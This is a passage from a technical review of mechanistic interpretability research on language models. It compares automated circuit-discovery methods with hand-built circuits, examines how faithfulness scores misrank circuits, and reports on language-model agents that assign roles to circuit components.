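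Bayat Makou and colleagues next tested whether the edges found in only one band helped that band specifically. Alone, these edges never produced the right answer. When added to the edges that all conditions shared, they improved accuracy on the other bands by 81% to 97% as much as on their own. The same number of random edges helped very little. In every model above 70 million parameters, the edges shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' accuracy. Swapping internal signals between bands also indicated that the bands used the same computation.

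In the largest model, however, circuits found on rarer words were 92% accurate on common words, while circuits found on common words were only 72% accurate on rarer ones, even though the full model was at least 93% accurate in every frequency band. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to size, since the circuits for rare words were larger and contained more of the other circuits' edges. Their explanation is plausible, because the pattern did not appear in subject-verb agreement, where circuits for rare words were not consistently larger.

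This negative result is convincing only if the tests could have detected a real difference. To check this, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. In six of these models, direct ablation confirmed that copying and recall used different components, and the original tests detected the difference.

The stable part of the copying circuits is the mechanism that joins previous-token heads to induction heads, which a researcher would recognise. Between 85% and 100% of this mechanism appeared in all five conditions. The edges that varied often involved heads with diffuse attention or that attend mostly to the start of the text. Only 1% to 2% of the edges unique to one band appeared in all three searches on that band.

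If two ACDC runs on the same task share only 39% of their edges, we cannot expect ACDC to match a hand-built circuit much more closely. The EAP and EAP-IG circuits shared between 28% and 60% of their edges with ACDC's. A missing edge is therefore weak evidence that a search has found a different mechanism, though if a whole class of heads is missing, that is stronger evidence that the circuit it found is incomplete.

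Bayat Makou and colleagues had no hand-built circuit for their task, so they did not test whether a hand-built circuit and an automatically found one are interchangeable in the same way. Their circuits also do not distinguish between uses of the same connection at different token positions, so two circuits could both include a head with two jobs, like the one in Docstring, but rely on it for different things.

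## Does the more faithful of two equal-sized circuits explain the model better?

The more faithful of two equal-sized circuits does not necessarily explain the model better. Two reasonable measures of faithfulness can rank the circuits in opposite orders, and a circuit that scores well on both can still differ from the computation the model performs. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng and colleagues studied how often the measures conflict on equal-sized circuits.

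### When two scores disagree

Geng and colleagues scored each circuit on two sets of 100 prompts. On the validation set, they measured its KL divergence from the full model. On the held-out set, they measured answer agreement or, for Greater-Than, the share of valid end years. If W has the better KL divergence of two circuits but B has the higher agreement, they call the pair misranked:

agreement(B) > agreement(W), but KL(M ‖ W) < KL(M ‖ B)

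Suppose circuit W has a KL divergence of 0.30 from the model and agrees with it on 94% of prompts, while circuit B has a KL divergence of 0.35 and agrees on 97%. A researcher who chose the circuit with the lower KL divergence would pick W, even though B agrees with the model more often.

They first looked for such pairs without running any search. They took a reference circuit, removed some of its edges at random and added the same number from outside. For IOI they replaced between 1 and 722 of the 963 edges, which gave 180 edited circuits and 16,110 pairs. They calculated KL divergence with three kinds of replacement value, but always measured agreement with values from other prompts. The table gives the share of pairs that they misranked:

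| Task | KL with values from other prompts | KL with means | KL with zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| Greater-Than | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
| Docstring | 5.6% | 12.7% | 18.6% |
| Acronym | 7.8% | 20.2% | 33.8% |

They then compared circuits that the same search found for the same task. With values from other prompts, KL divergence misranked 13.2% of circuit pairs from the learned mask, 15.9% from EAP, 20.6% from ACDC and 24.4% from EAP-IG.

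These higher rates don't show that searches produce especially misleading circuits. The edited circuits include many pairs that are easy to rank, such as one circuit with a single edge replaced and another with three quarters of its edges replaced. Among IOI circuits with a single edge replaced, the rate was 26%. Circuits from the same search are also often similar in quality, which makes them harder to rank.

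Other scores had the same problem. Across all the search results, logit difference misranked 16.4% of pairs and the difference in probability between right and wrong answers misranked 17.6%, compared with 18.0% for KL divergence. The choice of score mattered more on some tasks. On the edited Docstring circuits, the probability difference misranked 53% of pairs, even with values from other prompts.

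### Context distortion

Geng and colleagues blame a side effect of ablation that they call context distortion. It arises as follows:

1. In a normal run, a component in the circuit receives signals from components both inside and outside the circuit.
2. The test replaces the signals from outside.
3. The component computes its output from this mixture, so its output can change even though the circuit includes it.
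4. Later components in the circuit receive the changed output, and the effect can reach the final answer.

Suppose a model adds the outputs of two components. The first computes ReLU(s + c − 1) and the second computes 0.6 · s. On one prompt, s is 2 and c is 1, so the components contribute 2 and 1.2. Compare two circuits of equal size that both include the source of s but not the source of c. One keeps the first component and the other keeps the second. If c is replaced with 0, the first component's output falls to 1, while the second's stays at 1.2. The circuit with the second component therefore comes closer to the full model's output of 3.2, although the first component contributes more in a normal run.

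To test this explanation, Geng and colleagues chose 100 pairs of circuits from the search results that KL divergence ranked in the wrong order on both sets of prompts. The circuits in each pair differed by at least half a point of agreement. They then restored some of the signals outside the circuits to the values that the full model produces on the same prompt. They grouped these signals by the component that receives them and tried ten random selections at each of five levels, from 80% of the groups down to 5%. They counted a restoration as successful if it reversed the KL ranking on both sets.

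Restoration succeeded for 96 of the 100 pairs, and for 60 of those, restoring about 5% of the groups was enough. The typical restoration at that level changed the inputs of one component, along 17 connections.

This is good evidence that the ranking depends on the replacement values, but weaker evidence that context distortion caused the original error. The search had up to 50 attempts per pair. If each attempt independently had only a 10% chance of reversing the ranking, at least one would succeed 99.5% of the time. Checking the result on held-out prompts rules out reversals that work only on the validation prompts, but the rankings could still be easy to reverse in general. The gaps were often small, with a median KL divergence gap of 0.04 among the misranked search results for the four pretrained-model tasks when the replacement values came from other prompts.

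The experiment lacks a control set of correctly ranked pairs. If random restorations reversed those pairs just as easily, the 96 successes would mainly show that close rankings are unstable. Geng and colleagues say they did not run matched random controls.

Restored signals may also do part of the task for the circuit. In the example above, the source of c arguably belongs in the circuit, in which case the low score correctly reflects an omission. Geng and colleagues suggest that future searches should represent such supporting inputs explicitly and test whether their sources belong in the circuit. It is difficult to decide which inputs are part of the mechanism and which only keep it working.

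### Which score is wrong?

The held-out agreement score comes from an ablated model too. In the example with s and c, measuring agreement with the same replacement value would also favour the second component. Context distortion can therefore affect both the agreement score and the score it is used to test.

This matters most for the results with means and zeros, where the two scores use different replacement values. The 53.4% rate on Greater-Than shows that zero ablation and resample ablation rank the edited circuits very differently, but it doesn't show which ranking is right. If Geng and colleagues had used zeros to measure agreement, they might have concluded that resample ablation was at fault instead.

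Even with the same replacement values, KL divergence and agreement measure different things. A small change in probability can alter the top answer when two answers are nearly tied, while a much larger change can leave it the same. Geng and colleagues acknowledge this and ask whether choosing by KL divergence loses much agreement in practice. Choosing by agreement has a drawback too, since in every misranked pair it means taking the circuit with the worse KL divergence. A circuit needs a low KL divergence to explain the model's confidence, though high agreement may be enough if it only has to explain which answers the model chooses.

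The losses are mostly small when both scores use values from other prompts. Across the four tasks, the median loss was 1 percentage point for the edited circuits and 0.67 points for the search results. On IOI, one answer out of 300 tests changes the score by a third of a point. Many of these reversals might disappear with another 100 prompts, since the sampling error is one point or more on most tasks.

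Under resample ablation, choosing by KL divergence lost at least 5 points of agreement in only 333 of 50,535 pairs of edited circuits and 36 of 5,316 pairs of search results, about 0.7% of each group. Under zero ablation, it lost that much in 21% of the pairs of edited circuits. KL divergence under resample ablation therefore seems good enough to reject a circuit with much lower agreement, but not to choose between two with similar agreement.

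### What this does to the hand-built circuits' lead

Hand-built circuits and the best automatically found ones are often this close. The table shows how many comparisons between a hand-built circuit and a search result KL divergence misranked, with values from other prompts:

| Task | EAP | EAP-IG | ACDC | Learned mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0 of 30 | 23 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Greater-Than | 1 of 30 | 7 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 17 of 30 |
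| Docstring | 3 of 24 | 9 of 28 | 4 of 24 | 1 of 30 |
| Acronym | 1 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 0 of 30 |

On IOI, logit difference misranked only 4 of the 30 comparisons with EAP-IG. The simplest explanation is that 23 of EAP-IG's circuits had lower agreement than the hand-built one, 4 had higher agreement and 3 tied with it. If so, KL divergence ranked all 30 above the hand-built circuit, and logit difference ranked all 30 below it. That would mean EAP-IG's circuits match the model's full set of probabilities better, while the hand-built circuit favours the right name more strongly. The hand-built circuit's one-point lead in agreement doesn't settle which explains the model better.

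The Acronym result probably has a similar cause. On average, ACDC's circuits had lower agreement than the hand-built one, but all six seem to have ranked higher by KL divergence.

The hand-built IOI circuit's lead over ACDC's circuit is more secure, because KL divergence and agreement ranked the two in the same order in all 30 comparisons. The order was also the same when Geng and colleagues calculated KL divergence with zero ablation. With mean ablation, however, KL divergence misranked the circuits in all 30 comparisons, which must mean that ACDC's circuit came out ahead in nearly every case.

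### Models with a known mechanism

With GPT-2 Small, nobody can check a circuit against the true mechanism, but with the purpose-built transformers of InterpBench one can. Geng and colleagues used ten of its tasks and ran each search with the same number of edges as the known circuit. The table gives answer agreement as a percentage, averaged over the different circuits that each search found:

| InterpBench task | Edges | Known circuit | EAP-IG | EAP |
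|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 | 587 | 99.93 | 100.00 | 59.07 |
| 97 | 127 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 25.82 |
| 2 | 177 | 97.78 | 100.00 | 99.70 |
| 82 | 176 | 99.44 | 100.00 | 98.07 |
| 111 | 112 | 97.33 | 99.79 | 97.07 |
| 45 | 110 | 98.22 | 99.70 | 98.01 |
| 58 | 111 | 98.78 | 100.00 | 95.69 |
| 93 | 111 | 99.89 | 100.00 | 97.57 |
| 103 | 111 | 99.41 | 100.00 | 96.66 |
| 25 | 72 | 99.33 | 99.97 | 99.14 |

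EAP-IG scored the same as the known circuit on one task and higher on the other nine. Identical circuits get identical scores, so at least some of EAP-IG's circuits on those nine tasks must differ from the known one. A researcher who chose the circuit with the highest agreement would not choose the known mechanism on those nine tasks.

EAP-IG may still have found the mechanism, because the known circuits contain many spare edges left over from converting nodes into edges. It could have found all the important edges and filled the rest of its circuit with others that improve the match to the full model. It could also have found a different set of edges that gives the same answers. Matching the model as well as the known circuit, or better, therefore doesn't prove that a search recovered the mechanism.

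InterpBench also exposes a problem with the definition of misranking. On tasks 2, 58 and 103, KL divergence with zeros ranked the known circuit above all 85 of EAP-IG's circuits. Geng and colleagues counted each of these comparisons as an error because EAP-IG's circuits had higher agreement. One of the 96 restorations they counted as successful was on task 2, where restoring the signals moved EAP-IG's circuit above the known mechanism. They state that they judge circuits by agreement, whichever one is the reference, and that their results concern behaviour, not whether a circuit is the true mechanism.

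The edited InterpBench circuits give clearer evidence about ablation, because a randomly damaged version of the known circuit shouldn't outrank the original. With zero ablation on task 93, ranking by KL divergence was wrong in 129 of 180 such comparisons, and the higher-ranked circuit had 61 points less agreement on average. With resample ablation, which uses values from other prompts, the ranking was wrong in only 50 of 1,769 comparisons across the ten tasks, and the loss in agreement was always less than 5 points. Resample ablation was therefore much safer than zero ablation for recognising the known circuit among damaged copies.

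### Statistical tests on published circuits

Another way to judge a circuit is to list the properties that a good explanation should have and test each one. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, did this for six circuits. Two came from the compiled models that compute the share of x's and reverse a list. The other four were the hand-built circuits for IOI, Greater-Than, Docstring and induction, where a small transformer continues a pattern it has seen earlier in the text. Their three strictest tests were:

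- **Equivalence.** The circuit and the full model should be equally likely to get the higher score on a given prompt. With the tolerance that they chose, the circuit should score higher on between 40% and 60% of prompts.
- **Independence.** With the circuit ablated, the remaining model's score should carry no information about the full model's score. If the two still vary together across prompts, the circuit has left out something relevant to the task.
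- **Minimality.** Removing any edge should change the circuit's score by more than removing an irrelevant edge would. Nobody knows in advance which edges are irrelevant, so they added random paths to the circuit and measured the effect of removing an edge from those.

For the last test, the effect of removing edge e is

δ(e) = average of |score(C) − score(C without e)|

and a necessary edge should have a larger effect than at least 90% of the random ones. The results were:

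| Test | Two compiled models | Induction | IOI | Greater-Than | Docstring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Independence | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Minimality | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |

The equivalence test ignores the size of each difference, so a circuit that scores 0.01 below the model on every prompt fails, while one that scores 2 above on half the prompts and 2 below on the rest passes. A circuit passes the equivalence and independence tests when there isn't strong enough evidence against it, so a bad circuit can also pass because there is too little data. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often this happens.

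The minimality failures are easier to interpret. Shi and colleagues removed edges from least to most important and found that the Greater-Than circuit stayed about as faithful after losing half its edges, as did the IOI circuit after losing about 20%. Removing more edges sometimes made the IOI circuit more faithful and sometimes less, perhaps because of its negative heads.

Shi and colleagues used the set-up of Conmy and colleagues, who added MLP connections in bulk, so many of the unnecessary edges may be those connections. The test result therefore depends on how the circuits were converted into edges as well as on the circuits themselves.

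In more forgiving tests, Shi and colleagues found that ablating any of the four hand-built circuits did more damage than ablating equally large random circuits from the rest of the model. But for IOI and Greater-Than, ablating the entire model did less damage than ablating only the circuit. When ablation replaces the model's values with those from a corrupted prompt, ablating everything gives the model's normal answer to that prompt. Ablating only the circuit leaves a mixture of clean and corrupted signals, which can apparently push the answer further from the original. This pattern did not appear when ablation used zeros instead, so the damage from removing a circuit is also an unreliable guide to its quality.

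Shi and colleagues didn't test any automatically found circuits, so their tests don't show whether these do better or worse than hand-built ones. ACDC might do well on minimality, since it deletes edges that make little difference. It would have no such advantage on independence if it left out backup heads.

### Where hand-built circuits fail most badly

A circuit can be faithful on average and still leave out something important on a group of prompts. For each of three hand-built circuits, Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso combined 1,000 clean prompts with 1,000 corrupted prompts and calculated KL divergence for all one million pairs.

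| Circuit | Average KL | 99th percentile | Worst pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Greater-Than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

The KL divergence is high on average, not just in the worst cases. Conmy and colleagues measured 0.44 for the IOI circuit, about a twelfth of the average here. The difference is probably due mainly to the choice of corrupted prompts. In the earlier IOI set-up, the two prompts differed only in their names. Here they could also mention different places and objects, so the ablated parts of the model carried information about another scene. A circuit meant only to explain the choice between two names need not preserve information about the scene.

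The worst IOI pairs often involved romantic objects, such as a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. If so, the circuit is missing something that an average over many objects would mostly hide. Their prompts included only eight objects, so there may be other exceptions.

Seven of the ten worst Docstring pairs had the same corrupted prompt. It contained an argument called "file", and the circuit tended to predict "file" even though the clean prompt didn't contain it. The answer came from the replacement values, which is an example of what Geng and colleagues call context distortion. This also shows that something outside the circuit can strongly affect the prediction.

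The Greater-Than circuit did better. Even in its ten worst cases, its most likely answer matched the model's. Its failures followed a simple, predictable pattern. They occurred when the start year was late in the century, such as 94, so that few answers were valid, while the corrupted prompt ended in 01 and allowed almost any year. But it failed all three of Shi and colleagues' strict tests, so a circuit can be robust to unusual prompts and still contain unnecessary edges.

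Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso did not test automatically found circuits, so the failures on romantic objects and the "file" argument are not evidence that automatic searches find better circuits. A search that averages its scores over prompts could miss a rare mechanism as easily as a person could. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest guiding the search with worst-case scores, which might produce more robust circuits.

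### Trying a circuit on another version of the task

If a circuit captures how a model does a task, it should also work when the wording changes. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (May 2026), Daking Rai, Mor Geva and Ziyu Yao tested this with circuits that EAP-IG found in GPT-2 Small and two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the complexity, syntax or subject matter. The tasks were IOI, addition, continuing a repeated sequence, and entity binding, where the model has to recall which object is in which box.

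They found a separate circuit for each variant, keeping 5% of the model's edges, and ran it on the other variants. A circuit failed to transfer from variant i to variant j if

f(circuit for j, on j) − f(circuit for i, on j)

was larger than they would expect from the choice of test prompts. Here f is the normalised faithfulness score. They tested 136 pairs of variants:

| Task | Works both ways | Works one way | Works neither way |
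|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

A circuit could be much less faithful on other variants of the same task. In one model, a circuit for recalling the first object in the prompt had a faithfulness of 0.93 when the question was about that object, but 0.27 when it was about the eighth. High faithfulness on one set of prompts is therefore weak evidence that a circuit explains the whole task.

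The seven pairs that failed both ways are the best evidence that the model uses different mechanisms within one task. The 86 one-way failures are more simply explained by one circuit containing most of the other plus some extra parts. Edge overlap hardly distinguishes the cases, with a median of 54% for pairs that worked both ways, 55% for those that worked one way and 45% for those that failed both ways.

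Some of the failures may also come from the method. Rai and colleagues used a threshold that allowed for variation between test prompts but not between repeated searches on the same task. They also took their replacement values from corrupted prompts, and Bayat Makou and colleagues had found that an apparent advantage for specialised circuits disappeared when they changed the replacement values. Repeating the seven clearest cases with another kind of ablation would be worthwhile.

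A second experiment shows why finding one circuit for all the variants isn't a solution. Rai and colleagues gave EAP-IG a mixture of addition and entity-binding prompts in Llama 3.1 8B:

| Prompts used in the search | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Each separate circuit works poorly on the other's task, but the mixed circuit does well on both. Of its edges, 28% appear in both separate circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit and 55% only in the entity-binding circuit. The search has apparently combined two mechanisms, which the faithfulness score does not reveal. Interpreting the mixed circuit as a single algorithm would therefore be wrong, even though it is at least as faithful as the separate circuits.

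Rai and colleagues propose grouping prompts before the search by which edges matter for each one. This largely separated the two variants in all seven pairs that had failed both ways. The resulting circuits showed a clear division of labour in four of the seven, compared with some division in two with random grouping. For the other pairs, their method was not consistently better than random grouping, so it can reveal large differences between mechanisms but not yet subtle ones.

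They did not test hand-built circuits on these variants. A person can avoid some mixing of algorithms by choosing prompts that allow only one, as Heimersheim and Janiak did for Docstring, but the resulting circuit may also fail on other versions of the task. Building a circuit by hand doesn't guarantee that it works equally well on every variant, since the IOI circuit scores lower when the repeated name comes second.

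## What happens when human knowledge guides the search?

Researchers can give a search some structure before it starts and leave the pruning to the algorithm. They have tried specifying which words play the same part in different prompts, or which internal state the computation passes through. Both methods have produced smaller circuits at the same faithfulness. A person still has to work out what the parts of the circuit do, which is much harder in large models.

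### Scoring edges at each word

The hand-built IOI circuit specifies the word at which each head acts, but EAP and most other searches keep an edge at every position or at none. They decide by adding up its scores over the whole prompt. Haklay and colleagues identify two errors that this causes, and an invented prompt of 12 words shows both:

| Edge | Score at each word | Total | Largest single effect |
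|---|---|---|---|
| a | 8 at one word, −8 at another, 0 elsewhere | 0 | 8 |
| b | 6 at one word, 0 elsewhere | 6 | 6 |
| c | 1 at every word | 12 | 1 |

Edge c ranks first by total score because its many small scores add up. Edge a ranks last because its scores cancel, although it has the largest effect at any one word.

Both errors are common in practice. Haklay and colleagues ranked GPT-2 Small's edges on IOI twice, once letting scores cancel across positions and once adding their absolute values. The top 1% of edges differed by 17.1% between the two rankings, but by only 3.9% between rankings that used the same rule on different samples of prompts. A similar test for the second error found differences of 17.5% and 3.6%.

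Position-aware edge attribution patching (PEAP) gives every edge a separate score at every token. It also scores the links inside a head that carry information from one token to another through its queries, keys and values. To score one of these links, PEAP replaces a query, key or value with its corrupted version, recalculates the head's output and, like EAP, multiplies the change by a gradient. The change in the head's output is exact, and only its effect on later layers is a linear estimate.

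Separating the graph by token position makes it much larger. For a 12-token Greater-Than prompt, GPT-2 Small's graph has 12 copies of its usual 32,491 edges, plus three edges per head for each pair of positions, or about 424,000 in total. On IOI, Llama-3-8B's graph averages 25.7 million edges.

### Dividing prompts into spans

Averaging a position's scores over many prompts makes sense only if the position means the same thing in all of them. That is true of Greater-Than, where every prompt has the same layout, but not of most tasks. Haklay and colleagues therefore use a schema, a list of meaningful spans that occur in the same order in every prompt and together cover all its tokens. One of their schemas for IOI divides a sentence like this:

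When | Mary | and | John | went | to the store, | John | gave a drink | to

The search treats each span as one position, however many tokens it has. To score an edge between two spans, it sums the scores of all the matching token edges in each prompt, then averages the sums over the prompts. Scores can still cancel inside a long span, so a good schema gives each important word its own span. To test the circuit, the researchers translate its edges back into token edges for each prompt and ablate all the other edges.

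Because a schema's spans must appear in a fixed order, Haklay and colleagues wrote two schemas for IOI, one for prompts that introduce the repeated name first and one for prompts that introduce it second, and searched the two groups separately. A single schema would have had to put both names in one span.

Besides saving many edges on Greater-Than, PEAP reached high answer agreement with much smaller circuits than plain EAP did on IOI and a third task, Winobias. The researchers plot these results as curves but don't give a ratio.

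Part of this reduction in size apparently comes from how edges are counted. An edge that a circuit keeps at all 12 tokens of a Greater-Than prompt counts 12 times, so dropping it from the 11 positions where it has no effect makes the circuit smaller without changing which components are connected. The smaller circuit is still a better description because it also shows where each connection matters. The comparison did not include EAP-IG, so the gain over the best fast search is unknown.

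### Schemas from people and from a language model

Writing a schema takes knowledge of the task and sometimes of the model. For IOI, Haklay and colleagues started from the word positions that Wang and colleagues had identified by hand. They also tried to automate schema writing with the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They gave Claude three groups of five prompts, and it wrote a schema for each group and merged the three into one. It then divided every prompt according to the merged schema. If it divided fewer than 80% of the prompts in a trial correctly, it had to start again.

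In a second version, Claude also received hints about which words influenced the output of the model under study. The researchers multiplied each token's embedding by the gradient of the task measure, applied a softmax to the results, and marked the tokens with above-average scores. Claude had to give any word marked in many prompts its own span.

Winobias tests gender bias. In one prompt, a doctor offers apples to a nurse "because she had too many of them", and the model has to say whom "she" refers to. The researchers kept only prompts on which the model wrongly chose the stereotypical answer, here the nurse. The table compares the circuits that PEAP found with each type of schema, first in the main experiment and then over three repetitions:

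| Task | Model | Main experiment | All three repetitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-Than | GPT-2 Small | Claude with hints about equal to people; without hints, worse for small circuits and better for large ones | Same pattern |
| IOI | GPT-2 Small | Claude close to people | Similar, though the gaps vary |
| IOI | Llama-3-8B | Claude slightly better | No clear difference |
| Winobias | Llama-3-8B | Claude with hints about equal to people | People best |

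The Greater-Than result comes from how the start year was divided into spans. People separated its first two digits from its last two, the division the task depends on, and so did Claude when given hints. Without hints, Claude put all four digits in one span.

On Winobias, the curves for all the schemas had similar shapes, but the human schema's curve reached the same agreement with fewer edges. Unlike the full model, some of the smaller circuits often gave the correct answer. They were less biased than the model and therefore less faithful to it.

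Claude's schemas varied in reliability from run to run, with between 48% and 100% of the divided prompts meeting the formal rules. The main experiment used the best of three runs for each task. GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B did not meet the researchers' standard.

The experiment by Haklay and colleagues shows that Claude can often replace a person in dividing the prompts, which was the only step people did. PEAP chose the edges in every case. The researchers conclude more broadly that their automatic pipeline finds circuits about as faithful as those human experts identify, but the experiment doesn't compare PEAP's circuits with hand-built ones.

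### Routing the search through a known state

A second way to guide a search is to specify what the model computes halfway through. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu, 2026) did this for refusal, or declining a harmful request, in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Earlier researchers had found that refusal depends heavily on one direction in a model's internal state. Subtracting the model's average state on harmless prompts from its average state on harmful ones gives this direction, and removing it makes the model refuse much less.

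Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu chose this direction at layer 15 as a waypoint and split the search in two:

1. EAP-IG looks for edges before layer 15 that restore the model's position along the refusal direction. This gave 699 edges.
2. A separate search looks for edges after layer 15 that turn the state there into a refusal.
3. The first circuit runs and passes its complete layer-15 state to the second.

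In the corrupted run, the model received the same harmful prompt but had the refusal direction removed in every layer. The researchers then calculated normalised faithfulness from how strongly the model leaned towards refusing at the end of the prompt. They compared the joined circuits with those from a direct search, which ranked all edges from input to output in one go:

| Edges | Two-stage search | Direct search |
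|---|---|---|
| 2,699 | 70.49% | 54.85% |
| 8,199 | 84.45% | 73.63% |
| 8,699 | 84.87% | 74.39% |
| 10,699 | 85.61% | 71.10% |
| 21,605 | – | 86.50% |

The two-stage circuit is more faithful than the direct search's circuit at every size they share. The direct search lost about three points of faithfulness when its budget grew from 8,699 to 10,699 edges, so some of the edges it added made the circuit less faithful.

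In the last row, the waypoint appears to halve the number of edges, but that figure is less certain than the others. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu required the direct circuit with 21,605 edges to form complete paths from the input, while the smaller direct circuits consisted only of the highest-scoring edges. Without this requirement, a direct circuit might have reached 86% with fewer edges.

The test also suits the two-stage method, because the corruption removes the refusal direction and the first search is for edges that restore it. The advantage might be smaller with a corrupted prompt that had different content, such as a harmless request, because that would change many other things about the model's state.

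How much a waypoint helps also depends on whether the behaviour passes through it. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu tried two directions for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. With complete paths from the input, the first stage alone needed 16,451 edges to pass 85% for one direction, over 20 times as many as for refusal. For the other direction, their largest circuit had 14,656 edges and reached only 77.1%. They did not compare two-stage and direct searches for sycophancy, so the evidence for the method comes from one behaviour in one model.

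A waypoint with a known meaning lets a person say what each half of the circuit does. The first half produces the refusal signal, and the second acts on it. But each half is a large group of edges, and the roles of the individual components inside it are still unidentified.

### A thousand edges in CodeLlama-13B

Bhaskar and colleagues faced the same problem when they applied Edge Pruning to CodeLlama-13B. The model had to evaluate logical expressions such as "((not False) and False) or (False and True)", which is false. They found one circuit for prompts with an instruction and one for prompts with three solved examples. Each search took about 35 hours on 32 H100 GPUs.

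| Circuit | Edges | Correct, instruction | Correct, examples | Agreement with model, instruction | Agreement with model, examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 3,872,820 | 82.00% | 89.25% | 100% | 100% |
| From instruction prompts | 1,041 | 79.25% | 74.50% | 90.00% | 79.00% |
| From prompts with examples | 1,464 | 75.75% | 87.25% | 84.50% | 91.25% |
| Edges in both circuits | 653 | 72.50% | 68.25% | 79.75% | 72.50% |

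Both circuits keep less than 0.04% of the edges and come within three points of the model's accuracy on their own kind of prompt. However, they match the model less closely than those accuracies suggest. The instruction circuit gives a different answer from the model on 10% of prompts, but the accuracy gap is smaller because some of the circuit's errors are offset by prompts that only the model gets wrong.

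Bhaskar and colleagues infer that the model largely uses the same mechanism for both kinds of prompt, because each circuit works fairly well on the other kind and the shared edges work fairly well on both. It is less clear how much the two mechanisms differ. The CodeLlama circuits share 35% of their combined edges, but some of the difference may come from the search rather than the prompts. When the researchers repeated searches in GPT-2 Small with the same prompts but different random starting points, the resulting circuits typically shared only 50% to 70%.

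The hand-built IOI circuit, which by coincidence also has 1,041 edges in one count, came with a role for each class of heads. For CodeLlama, Bhaskar and colleagues describe one small region with two heads:

- Head 8.16 attends from an "and" or "or" to the token just before it, where the left-hand side of the expression ends.
- Head 10.24 attends from the right-hand side back to the "and" or "or", and reads what head 8.16 wrote there.

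Together, the two heads have access to both sides and the operator, so they could calculate the result. The attention pattern is the same when the left-hand side is a long expression in brackets, whose value the model may not have worked out yet. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that the model guesses this value, moves on to the next step and checks the guess later. They did not test this idea with interventions, and they leave a full explanation of the circuit to future work.

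The search thus reduced nearly four million edges to about a thousand but did not identify the algorithm. To identify it, a person would still have to guess what each component does and test those guesses.

### How good are the roles that people assign?

Few hand-built circuits exist for models near this size. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash et al., 2026) collects six published circuits whose components have roles. Four are in models of at most 160 million parameters, and one is in GPT-2 Medium. The sixth is in the largest model, LLaMA-7B, where researchers sorted 64 heads into four groups that track which object is in which box.

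The published roles of heads are not always right either. One head in the IOI circuit of Pythia-160M is labeled a "previous token head", but on 150 ordinary texts it attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time. In LLaMA-7B, several heads did not consistently match the description of their group.

Haklay and colleagues also tested the groupings without relying on anyone's description. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output. They swapped every pair of heads in five of the circuits and used the results to calculate a silhouette score for each grouping. The score runs from −1 to 1 and is high when heads resemble their own group more than any other. On IOI in GPT-2 Small, the human grouping scored 0.21, while random groupings averaged −0.28. The human grouping scored above the random average on all five circuits, though it scored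 only 0.02 on one circuit in GPT-2 Medium. The human groupings therefore reflect real similarities between heads, more clearly in some circuits than in others.

### Handing the explanation to a language model

That study mainly tested whether a language model could assign the roles. Claude Opus 4.1 received the components of each circuit and tools for patching them and inspecting their attention. Its explanations often matched the published ones, but its groupings were less coherent than the human ones on all five circuits, averaging 0.03 on IOI.

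Even the matches are hard to interpret, because Claude could recite much of the published IOI circuit from memory, including head numbers and roles. When Haklay and colleagues replaced most of the experimental results with noise, Claude's explanations became much worse, so Claude was not relying on memory alone.

Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) reduced this problem in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* by using 84 small transformers with known but little-studied circuits. An agent had to choose one of five roles for each of 163 components. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was right 79% of the time, compared with 44% for always choosing the most common role. These circuits have only about two components each, so the task is far easier than explaining a circuit with a thousand edges.

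They also tried a circuit with ten components that adds three numbers in Llama-3-8B, and human judges rated the descriptions:

| Model | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Gemini's usual mistake was to assume that a component caused the answer because the component's output was correlated with the answer. On the small transformers, Gemini's descriptions had been the best of the four models tested, but that success did not carry over to a naturally trained model.

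The stronger models nearly always based their guesses on what they had observed, and most failures came in testing those guesses. Some of their experiments checked only part of the claim, and others failed because of programming errors. Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, a general coding agent, without prescribing a procedure. It intervened on the model's components in only 15, and in four it worked out an answer from the example inputs and outputs without loading the model.
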